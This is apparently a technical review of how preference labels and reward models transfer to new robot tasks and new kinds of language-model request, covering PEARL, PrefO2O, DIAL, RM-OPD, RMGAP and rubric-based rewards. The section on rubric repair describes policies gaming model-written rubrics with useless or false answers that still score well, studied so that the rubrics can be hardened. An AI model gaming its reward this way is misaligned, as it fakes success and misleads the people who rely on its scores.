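$$\sum_{i,i',j,j'} \big|d_s(x_i,x_{i'}) - d_t(y_j,y_{j'})\big|^2\; T_{ij}\,T_{i'j'}$$

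Here d_s and d_t are the distances within each task. The entry T_ij says how much of source clip *i* goes to target clip *j*, and every clip has the same total weight. The matrix is called the transport matrix, and its entries can be fractions, so one target clip can match several source clips in part. The transferred label is then a weighted vote:

$$z(y_j,y_{j'}) = \sum_{i}\sum_{i'\neq i} T_{ij}\,T_{i'j'}\; z(x_i,x_{i'})$$

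where *z* is 1 if the second clip of the pair is better and 0 if the first is. PEARL rescales the votes to run from 0 to 1 and rounds them.

Some of these labels will be wrong. To make the reward model less sensitive to any one wrong label, it is trained to predict a distribution for each step's reward, with a mean and a variance, instead of a single number. Training applies the usual loss to the means and adds a second loss, normally with a tenth of the weight, for rewards drawn at random from the distributions. A further term stops the variances from shrinking to zero. When Liu and colleagues flipped up to 30% of the scripted labels at random, this model did better than an ordinary reward model, especially at the higher rates.

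| Source task | Target task | Accuracy of transferred labels | Policy success, transferred labels | Policy success, scripted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button Press | Window Open | 87.0% | 88.0% | 89.2% |
| Button Press | Door Close | 78.0% | 78.4% | 94.8% |
| Button Press | Drawer Open | 76.6% | 84.0% | 96.6% |
| Button Press | Sweep Into | 69.5% | 80.0% | 86.0% |
| Faucet Close | Window Open | 87.0% | 88.8% | 89.2% |
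| Faucet Close | Door Close | 72.0% | 86.4% | 94.8% |
| Faucet Close | Drawer Open | 77.0% | 90.8% | 96.6% |
| Faucet Close | Sweep Into | 68.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% |
| Square | Can | 70.0% | 34.8% | 35.6% |
| Square | Lift | 63.2% | 74.4% | 68.8% |

The last two rows come from Robomimic, a benchmark built on recordings of people operating a robot arm. Over the eight Meta-World pairs, policies trained on transferred labels succeeded 84.0% of the time, compared with 91.7% for scripted labels. When an ordinary reward model replaced the one with variances, the success rate with transferred labels was 76.5%. Labels based on how closely each target clip resembled a source clip led to success only 38.1% of the time, so the matching clearly helps.

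Accuracy fell as tasks grew less alike. Liu and colleagues report correlations of −0.43 and −0.67 between accuracy and two measures of the distance between tasks, though both figures are rough because they come from at most ten pairs of tasks. They also say that PEARL does worse when tasks are very different, as with different simulated running robots.

In the table, the choice of source task hardly matters for a given Meta-World target. Labels from pressing a button and from closing a faucet both give 87.0% on opening a window, and the gap between sources is about a point or less for two of the other three targets. If the old labels carried much information about their own task, the source should matter more.

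### What PEARL's tests put in

The source data are the reason it makes so little difference. In Meta-World, the source set was four clips, two from an expert policy and two from a random one, so the labels do little more than identify the two good clips. Using more clips barely changed the average accuracy on two pairs of tasks, which was 81.8% with 4 clips, 81.3% with 8 and 81.8% with 16.

The target side has a similar structure. PEARL sorts the target clips into two clusters by similarity, then repeatedly draws two clips from each and matches these four to the source clips. If one cluster holds good behaviour and the other bad, the accuracy of the labels depends mainly on whether the matching identifies the good cluster. Four of the six possible pairs compare clips from different clusters. If the method gets those four right and guesses on the other two, its average accuracy is 83%. If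 it picks the wrong cluster, it gets those four wrong and averages 17%. An overall average of 77% could therefore include a minority of groups of four in which nearly all the labels are wrong.

Liu and colleagues took the target clips from PEBBLE runs that had used scripted labels for the target task: 2,000 for opening a window or closing a door, 4,000 for opening a drawer and 8,000 for sweeping. PEARL doesn't use these labels, but they shaped the behaviour it learns from. The clips show a robot learning the task, so they probably include many successful attempts, and an offline algorithm can do well by recognising and copying them. The comparison with scripted labels used the same clips and only 100 to 1,000 labels.

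The result is still informative, because poor similarity labels on the same clips led to much worse policies. But calling it "zero-shot" is generous, because a developer with a new task and no labels would normally have no such clips either, only the random movements of an untrained robot.

### How a perfect match can reverse every label

The matching uses only distances, and these don't measure whether a clip is good. A small example, reasoned from the formula rather than taken from reported results, shows how this can go wrong.

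Suppose the source task is pressing a button. Its two expert clips are nearly identical, 1 apart, while its two random clips are 5 apart. The target task is wiping a table. There are many good ways to wipe a table, so the two good clips are 5 apart. The arm barely moves in either bad clip, so those two are 1 apart. In each task, every good clip is 10 from every bad one.

| Distance between | Pressing a button | Wiping a table |
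|---|---|---|
| The two good clips | 1 | 5 |
| The two bad clips | 5 | 1 |
| Any good clip and any bad clip | 10 | 10 |

Matching good clips with good ones twice pairs a distance of 1 with a distance of 5, and the formula gives this a mismatch score of 4. Matching the expert button presses with the idle arm preserves all six distances, for a score of 0. PEARL would choose the second matching and copy "expert beats random" as "idle beats wiping" for all four comparisons between a good clip and a bad one, so an agent trained on these labels would learn to keep still.

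Adding more clips with the same pattern would only reinforce the mistake. Modelling the reward's uncertainty wouldn't help either, because the wrong labels are consistent with each other. By contrast, Liu and colleagues flipped labels at random in their robustness test, so the correct majority could outweigh the errors.

Reversed matches can't have dominated any of the ten tests in the table, because none of the accuracies is below 50%. In the eight Meta-World tests, the good source clips came from a single expert policy, which probably acts in much the same way each time, and most of the target tasks also have one natural way to succeed. Reversed matches are more likely when the target task has many good solutions and one common way to fail.

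Related methods have produced reversals. *Cross-Domain Imitation Learning via Optimal Transport* (Fickinger, Cohen and colleagues, 2021) used the same kind of matching to make a simulated two-legged robot imitate another that runs like a cheetah. Depending on the random seed, the two-legged robot moved forwards or backwards. The two movements are mirror images, so all the distances within them are equal and the matching can't distinguish them. *Revisiting invariances and introducing priors in Gromov-Wasserstein distances* (Demetci, Redko and colleagues, 2023) describes the same problem in images of handwritten digits. Turning a 6 upside down gives a 9 without changing any distance between its points. In the paper's tests, the matching also confused 6 with 2, probably because one is close to the mirror image of the other.

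In the wiping example, the wrong match scores strictly better than the right one, which is worse than a tie between mirror images. The survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a poor measure of distance as one of the main reasons such methods produce misleading rewards. Demetci and colleagues add a term that compares the individual features of the two datasets, so a user can supply prior knowledge about which features correspond. For robots, a user might specify that the gripper's speed in one task corresponds to its speed in the other, which could stop the algorithm from matching a moving arm with an idle one.

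### Matching preferences in a learned space

PEARL compares raw states and actions, so differences between tasks or robots can outweigh the differences between good and bad behaviour. Wang and colleagues' method, PrefO2O, keeps the matching but compares more abstract descriptions of the clips, which it first learns from the source tasks.

A small network for each task converts its states and actions into a common format, and layers shared by all tasks turn each clip into a list of numbers, *z*. For a pair of clips A and B, another network compresses the difference z_A − z_B into a point in a "latent preference space". Training makes the points predict the human label, and also gives the points from each task a similar average and spread, so that it is hard to tell which task a point came from. At the same time, a reward model learns to score each clip using its *z*.

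On the target task, the robot starts with this reward model and collects its own clips. PrefO2O turns pairs of them into points and matches these to the points from the source tasks, again by Gromov–Wasserstein distance. The matched source pairs then vote on the label. Since votes can be wrong, each label gets a weight:

$$w = \max_k p_k \;\times\; \exp\!\big(-D/\bar D\big)$$

The weight is the product of two factors. The first is the share of the vote that went to the winning answer (first clip, second clip or tie). The second is e^(−D/D̄), where D is the compression network's error in reconstructing the target pair and D̄ is its average error on source pairs. A large D means that the pair is unlike anything in the source data. If the winning answer gets 70% of the vote and the pair's error is twice the average, the weight is 0.7 × e⁻² = 0.09. With 90% of the vote and half the average error,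 it is 0.9 × e^(−0.5) = 0.55. Most pairs are familiar early in training, and the share of unfamiliar pairs grows later.

Wang and colleagues collected 100 human labels for each source task and normally used three source tasks, or two when the benchmark had only two. At the 2017 pace, 300 labels take 15 to 25 minutes. The targets were five Meta-World tasks, two tasks from Robosuite (a second manipulation simulator), and a walking robot. With no labels from the target task, PrefO2O beat the other transfer methods and matched or exceeded policies trained with true rewards or labels. One source task was sometimes nearly as good as three.

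They also transferred preferences between robot bodies, with source tasks in Robosuite and targets in Meta-World or the reverse. PrefO2O dropped by 5 to 15 percentage points. PEARL's label accuracy collapsed, which makes sense because it compares raw states and actions. They report a similar collapse for RL-VLM-F, which is harder to understand because it gets its labels by showing a vision-language model images of the target task, so changing the source robot shouldn't affect it. Some other difference between the two tests may have contributed, so the size of PrefO2O's advantage across robot bodies is uncertain.

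Policies trained in simulation with PrefO2O succeeded on a real robot arm in 7 of 10 attempts at stacking cubes and 6 of 10 at a pick-and-place task. Policies trained with PEARL succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts at stacking and 1 of 10 at pick-and-place. Ten attempts per task is a small sample, but a difference of 13 successes to 3 across both tasks is unlikely to be luck.

Removing the learned space lowered PrefO2O's performance most consistently. Starting with an untrained reward model mainly slowed early learning, and on several tasks the policy later caught up. So some of the early speed comes from the old reward model rather than the transferred labels.

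In principle, the matching in PrefO2O could reverse every label. Swapping clips A and B reverses both the difference z_A − z_B and the label, so if the order of clips is arbitrary, the differences are roughly symmetric around zero. If the compression network preserves this symmetry, distances alone can't distinguish the correct match from the reversed one. The weights wouldn't reveal the error, since the votes would still agree and the pairs would still look familiar. PrefO2O had the highest label accuracy of the methods tested, so this can't have happened often, but an implementation should check for it.

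### Earlier methods with few labels

Wang and colleagues also ran Hejna and Sadigh's method, giving it the same source labels as PrefO2O and 100 real labels from the target task. It did poorly on every task. This is a fair test of which method to use when labels are scarce, but it is weak evidence about meta-learning with plenty of data. With three source tasks, pre-training had 300 labels instead of 1.5 million, and three tasks are few for an algorithm that has to learn how tasks vary. There were also only 100 target labels, compared with 200 to 2,500 in the original Meta-World tests with scripted labels.

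PEARL was also outside its usual conditions. Liu and colleagues designed it for a fixed set of stored clips, which in their tests already contained skilled behaviour. In the new comparison, it had to label the robot's behaviour as it learned, including the clumsy movements of early training. For transfer between robots, PEARL could run only after its missing inputs were filled with zeros. Its weak results there support the suspicion that its original success depended heavily on the stored clips.

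### What the shared preferences cover

PrefO2O assumes that the source and target tasks belong to one family of related tasks, such as robot manipulation, and that people's preferences in that family have a common structure. For example, Wang and colleagues say that people like efficient approaches and stable contact with objects, and dislike unnecessary motion. When they checked the learned space, they found that as points moved in the "preferred" direction, the better clip tended to bring the gripper closer to the object, follow a straighter path and move more smoothly. The link was strongest for getting closer and weakest for smoothness.

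None of these three qualities depends on what the robot should do once it reaches the object. A robot can approach a drawer handle directly and smoothly whether it is opening the drawer or shutting it. PrefO2O therefore provides good evidence that preferences shared by tasks can transfer between them. Such preferences can help a robot through much of a task. In Meta-World, reaching the object is often the hard part, and a robot that pushes against an open drawer or a window may finish the task almost by accident.

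The five Meta-World tasks in its tests were closing a drawer, pressing a button, opening a door, sweeping an object into a hole and closing a window. No two of them had opposite goals for the same object, although Meta-World contains several such pairs.

Suppose the source and target tasks are opposed, such as opening a drawer and closing it. In clip A the robot pulls the drawer out, and in clip B it pushes the drawer in. The source data contain many pairs like this, all labelled in favour of the open drawer, so the vote for A is nearly unanimous and the reconstruction error is small. This label is wrong for the target task, but because the weights measure how familiar a comparison is, it gets a weight of 0.55 with the numbers used earlier, about six times the weight of the unfamiliar pair.

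Wang and colleagues list a different limitation: PrefO2O may fail when the new preference depends on an aspect of behaviour that no source task involved. In the drawer example, the source labels cover the aspect that matters, how far the drawer is open, but they favour the wrong end of that range. Adding a window-closing task to the sources might make the votes less one-sided. But an even split between two answers still leaves the first factor at 0.5, so the method would keep using labels that are no better than guesses.

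The difficulty applies to any method that infers labels from clips and old labels alone. Given the same clips, PEARL and PrefO2O would produce the same labels whether the person wanted the drawer open or shut. On pairs where the two goals call for different labels, the labels can be right for only one goal, just as with a single reward model. PEARL's tests removed the goal's position from the robot's state, but clips can still reveal the goal, for example if they come from a robot that was already learning the target task, as PEARL's did.

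A few real labels would supply the missing information, but mixing them with transferred labels may not be enough. Liu and colleagues trained on sets of 100 labels, of which only 5 to 20 were scripted labels from the target task and the rest were transferred. On the window-opening task, where 87% of the transferred labels were right, even 5 scripted labels and 95 transferred ones outperformed 100 scripted ones. If the 95 had come from an opposed goal and were all wrong on the pair that mattered, they would outnumber the 5 scripted ones, and the formula for pooled labels would give a score gap of ln 19, or about 2.9, in the wrong direction.

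Using the real labels as a check before training would be safer. The developer could pick five pairs that differ in the outcome, such as a drawer left open and a drawer left shut, and ask a person about each. If the person answers correctly 90% of the time, the majority of five independent answers is right 99% of the time. When that majority contradicts the transferred labels, the developer should discard them, or at least the ones about the outcome, but can still keep the old preferences for direct and smooth movement.

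## Language-model reward models on new kinds of request

Label-transfer methods fail on opposed goals because their input doesn't include the goal. Reward models for language models seldom have this problem, because they score a request *x* together with an answer *y*, as R(x, y). But their input usually doesn't include the standard their raters applied. If the raters liked long, careful explanations, training builds that preference into the model's weights, where it affects the score of every answer.

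A request can therefore be new in its domain or in the standard for a good answer. Suppose the raters compared answers to history questions and preferred thorough ones. If the model then scores answers to chemistry questions, the domain is new. Thoroughness is still the right standard, but the model has to recognise it in unfamiliar material. If emergency dispatchers use the system and need one-line answers, the standard is new, and the right ranking of the same two answers can reverse. When the request doesn't mention this need, the limit for opposed goals applies again, and no reward model can be right under both standards.

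The raters are often language models. *RM-Distiller* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as standard practice, because human labels are expensive. One of the paper's baselines is a 3-billion-parameter model trained on pairs of answers labelled by GPT-4o. On RM-Bench, a benchmark that tests for style bias, this model got 91.9% of the easy pairs right and 13.6% of the hard ones, while GPT-4o itself scored 83.8% and 48.2%. Guessing would give about 50%, so the smaller model must have learned a cue that favours the wrong answer on hard pairs. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to differences in length, formatting and style between the answers in ordinary training pairs. A reward model may thus learn a standard that differs from the labeller's as well as from the developer's.

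### A new domain under the old standard

*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) distinguishes prompt shift, where the requests change, from response shift, where the requests stay the same but the answers come from a different source. Response shift also happens during training, as the policy's answers drift away from those the raters compared.

In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) tested a reward model trained on comparisons of English summaries by translating the source texts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German. Apart from errors it introduces, translation doesn't change which summary is better, so the standard for judging them stays the same.

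| Source text | Summaries | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Calibration error is the average gap between how confident the model is and how often it is right. Translating the summaries cost the model about 30% of its advantage over guessing, while translating the source text cost it much less. (A later survey, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, attributes the 65.7% to replacing words at random, but that was a separate experiment.)

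In the random-word experiment, LeVine and colleagues inserted, deleted or replaced words with increasing probability. When they changed the summaries slightly, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the model became overconfident. With heavy changes, confidence fell too and calibration was excellent. The mild case is more dangerous in practice because people are unlikely to trust a score for gibberish.

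Completely random source texts also lowered accuracy less than expected. The model could evidently judge many summaries without the text they summarised, perhaps from fluency alone. A reward model may therefore receive the request but make little use of it, as some robot reward models do with the instruction. This was one small model from 2023, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current ones.

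LeVine and colleagues tried to detect unfamiliar inputs using only the scores of the two answers, r₀ and r₁, combined as −log(e^r₀ + e^r₁). This worked poorly, since a threshold that caught 95% of the pairs with translated summaries also flagged about 71% of the ordinary English pairs.

Larger changes of domain can reduce a model's accuracy almost to chance. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* compares a reward model that writes out its verdict with an implicit one, a language model that is trained directly on preferences and whose probabilities serve as the score. In the experiments with RewardMATH, a set of mathematics comparisons, both scored 97% to 98% on familiar data. When the surface wording changed, the model that wrote its verdict still scored 91.8%, but the implicit one fell to 51.5%. When the domain changed, the gap was much smaller, with scores of 56.3%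 and 51.7% respectively.

Reward models transfer more easily to related domains. The survey by Liu and colleagues cites work in which a reward model trained on mathematics carried over to physics and chemistry but declined in psychology and history. In another experiment it cites, a reward model trained on easy mathematics problems helped a policy learn hard ones. The policy reached 34.0% accuracy, compared with 31.4% for ordinary fine-tuning on the full dataset of easy and hard problems. It probably helps that easy and hard problems are both judged on correctness. Reward models that reason in words before judging also tend to do somewhat better on unfamiliar material. In one comparison, two models built on the same base each picked the best of 32 answers to questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test outside their training data. The model that reasoned in words chose correctly 56.1% of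 the time, compared with 53.0% for the other.

### Three datasets that all reward "helpfulness"

Developers often treat "helpfulness" as one standard, but different datasets define it differently. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained reward models on one preference dataset and tested them on others in the same category. Among the three helpfulness datasets, Anthropic Helpful contains simple either-or choices by people, HelpSteer3 has graded preferences from several annotators per pair, and UltraFeedback derives its preferences from ratings by GPT-4. The preferred answers average 56, 389 and 275 tokens respectively (a token is a word or part of a word). With the original labels and a Llama model of 8 billion parameters, the accuracies were:

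| Trained on | Tested on Anthropic Helpful | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful | 72.6% | 67.8% | 71.5% |
| HelpSteer3 | 61.0% | 79.3% | 73.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 64.7% | 71.3% | 77.3% |

On each dataset's test, the model trained on that dataset's labels did best. The HelpSteer3 model would look excellent if tested only on HelpSteer3, but on Anthropic Helpful its accuracy was closer to chance than to that of the model trained on that dataset.

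The study's main subject is learning from weak labels. A small model learns from half of the original labels and then labels the other half, and a larger model learns only from the small model's labels. The concern is that the larger model loses useful general knowledge as it adapts to one dataset. To prevent this, Le and colleagues propose Representation Anchoring. They keep a frozen copy of the larger model as it was before this training and penalise the distance between the two models' internal representations of each answer:

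$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + \lambda\, \frac{1}{d}\,\big\lVert H - H_{\text{frozen}}\big\rVert^2$$

Here H is the list of *d* numbers the last layer uses to represent a token, and the penalty is averaged over the answer's tokens. A weight of λ = 0.0001 worked best. Larger weights kept the model from learning the preferences.

When the larger Llama model learned from weak HelpSteer3 labels, anchoring raised its accuracy on Anthropic Helpful from 54.4% to 61.2%. That matches the model trained on the original HelpSteer3 labels but is more than 11 points below the model trained on Anthropic Helpful. Averaged over all tests on unseen datasets, models trained on weak labels fell 6.4 points short of a model trained on the target dataset, and anchoring reduced this gap to 5.5 points. Models trained on the original labels still fell 5.2 points short, so anchoring recovered most of the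 accuracy lost to weak labels but almost none of the accuracy lost to changing datasets.

A difference in standards would explain this pattern, because preserving a model's general knowledge doesn't give it information about what another group of raters wanted. But Le and colleagues point out that the requests, the style of the answers, the labelling procedure and the raters' policy all changed together. We can't tell from the experiment how much each one contributed.

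### The same answers under four preferences

To isolate the effect of a new preference, an experiment has to keep the answers the same. Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, built a benchmark of 1,097 instances that does this. They constructed each instance as follows:

1. They took a request from an existing dataset of chat, writing, reasoning or safety questions.
2. Language models wrote four answers with very different combinations of formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure.
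3. A language model read all four answers and wrote four new requests, each meant to make a different answer the best choice.
4. Language models reworded each new request twice, which gave 12 requests per instance.

In one example, about the meaning of "armed robbery", a terse and highly formal answer suits a request for a precise legal definition, while a casual, wordy answer suits a request for an explanation to use in a community safety workshop for teenagers. The researchers checked that the answers to mathematics and coding questions were correct, so the right choice for those questions depends on style.

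Every pair of answers appears under two requests with opposite correct rankings, so a reward model that ignored the request would score 50% on pairs. It would also give the same ranking under all three wordings, so consistency is weak evidence that a model uses the request unless its accuracy is also high.

| Reward model | Pairs ranked correctly | Best of four chosen | Same ranking under three wordings |
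|---|---|---|---|
| Any model that ignores the request | 50% | 25% | 100% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (8B) | 70.0% | 49.2% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, ranking all four at once | 69.8% | 49.3% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, ranking all four at once | 67.8% | 46.8% | 10.1% |
| Qwen3-235B, scoring one at a time | 58.1% | 34.6% | 40.0% |

Zhou and Li tested 24 configurations, and the table includes the best on each measure of accuracy. Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO, an implicit reward model, ranked only 55.4% of pairs correctly, so its rankings hardly depended on what the user wanted. The dedicated model with 8 billion parameters did as well as a general one about 30 times its size and was far more consistent, so scale alone didn't solve the problem.

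The design can also be used to estimate how often a model correctly reverses its ranking. Let *a* be the share of answer pairs that a model gets right under both requests and *b* the share it gets wrong under both. It gets the rest right under only one request, so they count as half right, and its accuracy is ½ + (a − b)/2. With an accuracy of 70%, *a* exceeds *b* by 40 points. The best model therefore reversed its ranking correctly for between 40% and 70% of the pairs.

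Because each request states or implies the preference, these models had the information they needed. Their errors probably come from a general standard for good answers that the request only partly overrides. The benchmark may also account for some of the shortfall, because language models wrote both the requests and the answers, and a request meant for one answer may suit another nearly as well. Other models filtered the instances and the researchers inspected 20% of them by hand, which reduces but doesn't remove this risk. Zhou and Li also note that real preferences depend on more than five aspects of style.

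### Aligning two domains without new labels

When only the domain is new, a developer may be able to adapt the reward model with unlabelled examples. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* presents DIAL, a method that uses labelled pairs from a source domain and unlabelled answers from the target domain. DIAL adds two small networks to a language model, a reward head and a critic. The reward head learns from the source labels. The critic learns to tell the two domains apart, and how well it does this gives an estimate of the Wasserstein distance between them, the least total movement needed to turn one set of representations into the other. Training then adjusts the language model's representations to shrink that distance. The aim is for good answers in both domains to end up in the same region, where the reward head already gives high scores.

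A theorem supports the method. If ε_S and ε_T are the reward model's error rates in the source and target domains and W is the distance between the domains, then

$$\varepsilon_T \;\le\; \varepsilon_S + \tfrac{1}{2}\,K\,W$$

where K limits how sharply the reward can change as its input changes. Training lowers both terms on the right. The proof assumes that a single true reward holds in both domains.

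The experiments used a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters. The last column gives the result of training on target labels, which DIAL doesn't have.

| Transfer | Source labels only | DIAL | Target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Korean, Thai and Chinese (accuracy) | 0.621 | 0.661 | 0.659 |
| Tidied text to real internet posts (accuracy) | 0.671 | 0.703 | 0.727 |
| Parts of essays to whole essays (rank correlation) | 0.508 | 0.556 | 0.855 |

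For the translations, DIAL did as well as training on target labels. This case fits the theorem best, because a translated answer keeps its rank. In the essay test, the source labels covered fragments of student arguments, 10 to 100 words long, and the model had to score essays of 200 to 600 words. DIAL closed only about 14% of the gap to target labels. A simpler method, which ignores the target data and trains the model to keep generating good source answers while it learns the reward, reached 0.562, though DIAL was slightly ahead on another measure, Pearson correlation (0.577 against 0.567). Scoring whole essays probably requires judgements that scoring fragments doesn't, such as whether the parts fit together, and a model can't learn to make those by aligning representations.

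Transfer would be worse if the target users preferred whatever the source raters rejected. If the same answers appeared in both domains, a model with 10% error on the source would have 90% error on the target. The distance W would be zero, so the bound implies that the target error is no higher than the source error, but the bound assumes a single true reward, which is false here. The paper gives a related example from its odd-one-out task. If the source task is to pick the vegetable among fruits and the target task is to pick the fruit among vegetables, the model can align fruits with vegetables and still learn "not fruit", which is wrong for the target. The paper suggests more diverse target data as a remedy. That could expose a false match between categories, but unlabelled answers don't show whether users' preferences have changed.

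### Interference between domains

The usual alternative is to collect labels in every domain and train one model on all of them. This can make the domains interfere with each other. Su, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *RM-OPD*, studied reward models that write a critique of two answers before choosing one. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when its choice was right, and widened the training data in stages. On the benchmark RewardBench, its accuracy changed as follows:

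| Training data | Safety | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 71.9% | 86.6% | 86.8% |
| Mathematics | 68.9% | 96.4% | 91.6% |
| Mathematics and code | 68.0% | 94.0% | 93.4% |
| Mathematics, code and safety | 82.2% | 92.6% | 93.8% |

Training on mathematics also helped with code but lowered accuracy on safety. Adding code and then safety to the training lowered the model's mathematics score by nearly 4 points, though it still did better than the base model in every area.

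Su and colleagues explain this with the gradient of each domain's loss, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. If g_e is the gradient for domain *e*, λ_d the weight of domain *d* and η the size of a training step, the loss for domain *e* changes by about

$$\Delta \mathcal{L}_e \approx -\eta\Big[\lambda_e\lVert g_e\rVert^2 + \sum_{d\neq e}\lambda_d\,\langle g_e, g_d\rangle\Big]$$

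The first term is the domain's own progress, and the second is the effect of the other domains, which is harmful when their gradients oppose the domain's own. Suppose safety has a gradient of length 1, mathematics has one of length 3, their inner product is −1.5 and both weights are one half. The bracket is then 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25, so the safety loss rises even though half the weight is on safety.

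This conflict can be avoided, unlike the one between opening and closing a drawer. The reward model receives the request as input and can distinguish a mathematics problem from a dangerous question, so one function can be right about both. But it is difficult to find that function by training on everything at once.

RM-OPD avoids it by training a separate specialist model for each domain. A student model then writes its own critiques, and the training signal for each token depends on the probabilities that the student and the specialist for that domain give it. If the specialist gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.3, the signal is ln(0.6/0.3) = 0.69, which makes the student more likely to produce that token. The signal is negative when the specialist's probability is lower than the student's. This gives the student feedback on every step of its reasoning, whereas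 ordinary training only rewards the final choice.

Mathematics critiques are long and made up 63% of the student's tokens, so Su and colleagues rescaled the signals to give each domain its intended weight. Without rescaling, accuracy fell by 3.4 points on code and 2.5 on safety. The finished student averaged 91.6% over the three domains on RewardBench, compared with 89.5% for joint training and 91.7% for the three specialists, each tested on its own domain.

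The gains were smaller and less consistent outside mathematics, code and safety. On ordinary chat, the student scored 61.0%, the base model 59.4% and the jointly trained model 58.1%. On creative writing, the student beat the jointly trained model by 5.3 points at picking the best of several pieces, but scored 2.8 points lower at comparing pieces in pairs.

In an optional step, the specialists also receive written criteria for their domain, such as whether a response gives harmful help or refuses needlessly. The student never receives these criteria, but it learns from specialists that apply them. Adding the criteria raised average accuracy by 1.7 points and made the critiques about a quarter longer. It also builds the standard into the student's weights, so a developer who wants a different one has to retrain the student.

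### Supplying the standard at the time of judging

A more flexible option is to give the reward model the standard as an input, so that the score becomes R(x, y, c), where *c* is a written principle or a list of criteria. In principle, one model can then apply opposed standards, just as a robot reward model that takes an instruction can score opposed goals.

The survey by Liu and colleagues describes two designs. DeepSeek-GRM learns through reinforcement learning to write its own principles for each input and then judges by them. It can also sample several sets of principles and critiques, which lets a developer use more computation on a judgement. A model by Yu and colleagues instead follows principles that a person supplies, which is meant to let it adapt to a new task without retraining. When the standard is new, a model that writes its own principles can adapt them to the request, but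 if the request leaves out a preference, such as the dispatchers' need for one-line answers, the model can only produce a guess shaped by its training. Someone who knows about that need has to supply it.

A rubric is a more explicit form of the same idea. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution*, use rubrics in which each criterion has a weight between −10 and 10. Positive weights reward required content, and negative weights penalise errors. A language model acts as judge and decides which criteria an answer meets. The basic score is

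$$r(y) = \frac{\text{total weight of the criteria that } y \text{ meets}}{\text{total of all positive weights}}$$

For example, the armed robbery question could have a weight of 6 for a correct definition and 4 for statutory language. A formal answer that meets both criteria scores 10/10 = 1, and a plain answer that meets only the first scores 6/10 = 0.6. For the teenagers' workshop, the developer changes the second weight to −4, so the formal answer scores 2/6, or 0.33, and the plain one scores 6/6 = 1. Changing the weight is enough to reverse the ranking, as long as the judge still correctly identifies which answer contains statutory language. Rewording the criterion as "avoids statutory language" would make the scores depend more on how the judge interprets the wording.

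### How rubrics fail, and an attempt to repair them

Physicians wrote the rubrics for the 525 tasks in HealthBench Professional, a medical benchmark, but few developers could afford physician-written rubrics for every request in a training run. Language models can write rubrics cheaply, but policies learn to exploit these rubrics. For example, the criterion "mentions the dosage" rewards an answer that uses the word "dosage" without giving a safe amount.

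Dai and colleagues test each rubric before a policy trains on it. Their system works in five steps:

1. A language model, the proposer, writes a medical task and its rubric from reference texts.
2. An adversary reads the rubric and writes an answer that earns as many points as possible while being as useless as possible. The same model also writes an honest answer without reading the rubric.
3. If the honest answer doesn't win by at least 0.20, the system proposes new criteria. It keeps a positive criterion only if the honest answer meets it and the useless one doesn't, and a negative criterion only in the opposite case.
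4. It adopts the revised task and rubric if a fresh attack does less well than the previous one. After at most two rounds, the task enters the training set, even if the adversary can still win.
5. The policy trains on these tasks. Another model reviews its mistakes and the successful attacks, and rewrites the proposer's instructions.

Nearly 99% of the original rubrics failed the test in step 3. A narrow win for the honest answer also counts as a failure, so this figure is not the rate at which the useless answer won. Of the 12,147 attacks that Dai and colleagues classified, about a third contained false statements that no criterion penalised, and another third relied on a loose reading of a vaguely worded criterion.

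For a model with 27 billion parameters, the table gives the change in benchmark score, in points, after training on model-written medical tasks.

| Benchmark | Without rubric repair | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Professional (medicine) | +1.8 | +14.2 |
| PRBench Hard (finance and law) | +1.2 | +6.6 |
| ProfBench (chemistry, physics, finance and consulting) | +4.7 | +8.0 |

The repairs account for only part of the improvement, because the full system also rewrites the proposer's instructions during training and the baseline doesn't. In a test with a 9-billion-parameter model, the full system beat the baseline by 10.9 points, but only 2.7 of those points came from adding the adversary to a version that already revised its tasks and rubrics.

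The gains in finance, law and science also show a different kind of transfer from the one a reward model needs. The policy's skills transferred, but experts had written new rubrics to grade its answers in those fields, so no medical rubric had to score a legal answer. The result supports the idea that a better reward in one field can teach skills that are useful in others. Some of those skills may be specific to rubric grading, which all three benchmarks use, such as including concrete figures that a criterion is likely to require. ProfBench also has only 40 tasks.

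The rule for keeping criteria discards some useful ones. If the honest answer and the useless one make the same mistake, a criterion penalising that mistake applies to both, so the system discards it. The system also discards criteria that reward important content missing from the honest answer. The repairs can therefore separate sincere answers from cynical ones, but they can't make the rubric more demanding than the model's best attempt.

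### Whether reversing a criterion reverses the ranking

A written criterion may also have too little effect on a reward model with a strong learned preference. Suppose training left a reward model scoring long answers 2 points above short ones, and a criterion about length changes that gap by 1 point in either direction. Under "be thorough", the long answer leads by 3 points, and under "be brief", it still leads by 1. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the model's probability of preferring the long answer drops from 0.95 to 0.73. The criterion shifts the preference in the right direction, but a policy trained under "be brief" would still learn to write long answers.

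A judge can score well on ordinary accuracy while ignoring the stated criterion, because most criteria agree with what it already prefers. The criteria in RM-OPD, for example, favour sound derivations and working code, which the training labels already rewarded. A stricter test keeps the request and both answers fixed, replaces the criterion with its opposite, and counts a success only if the judge ranks the answers correctly both times. A judge that ignored the criterion would give the same ranking each time, so its ordinary accuracy on these pairs would be 50% and its score on this test would be zero.

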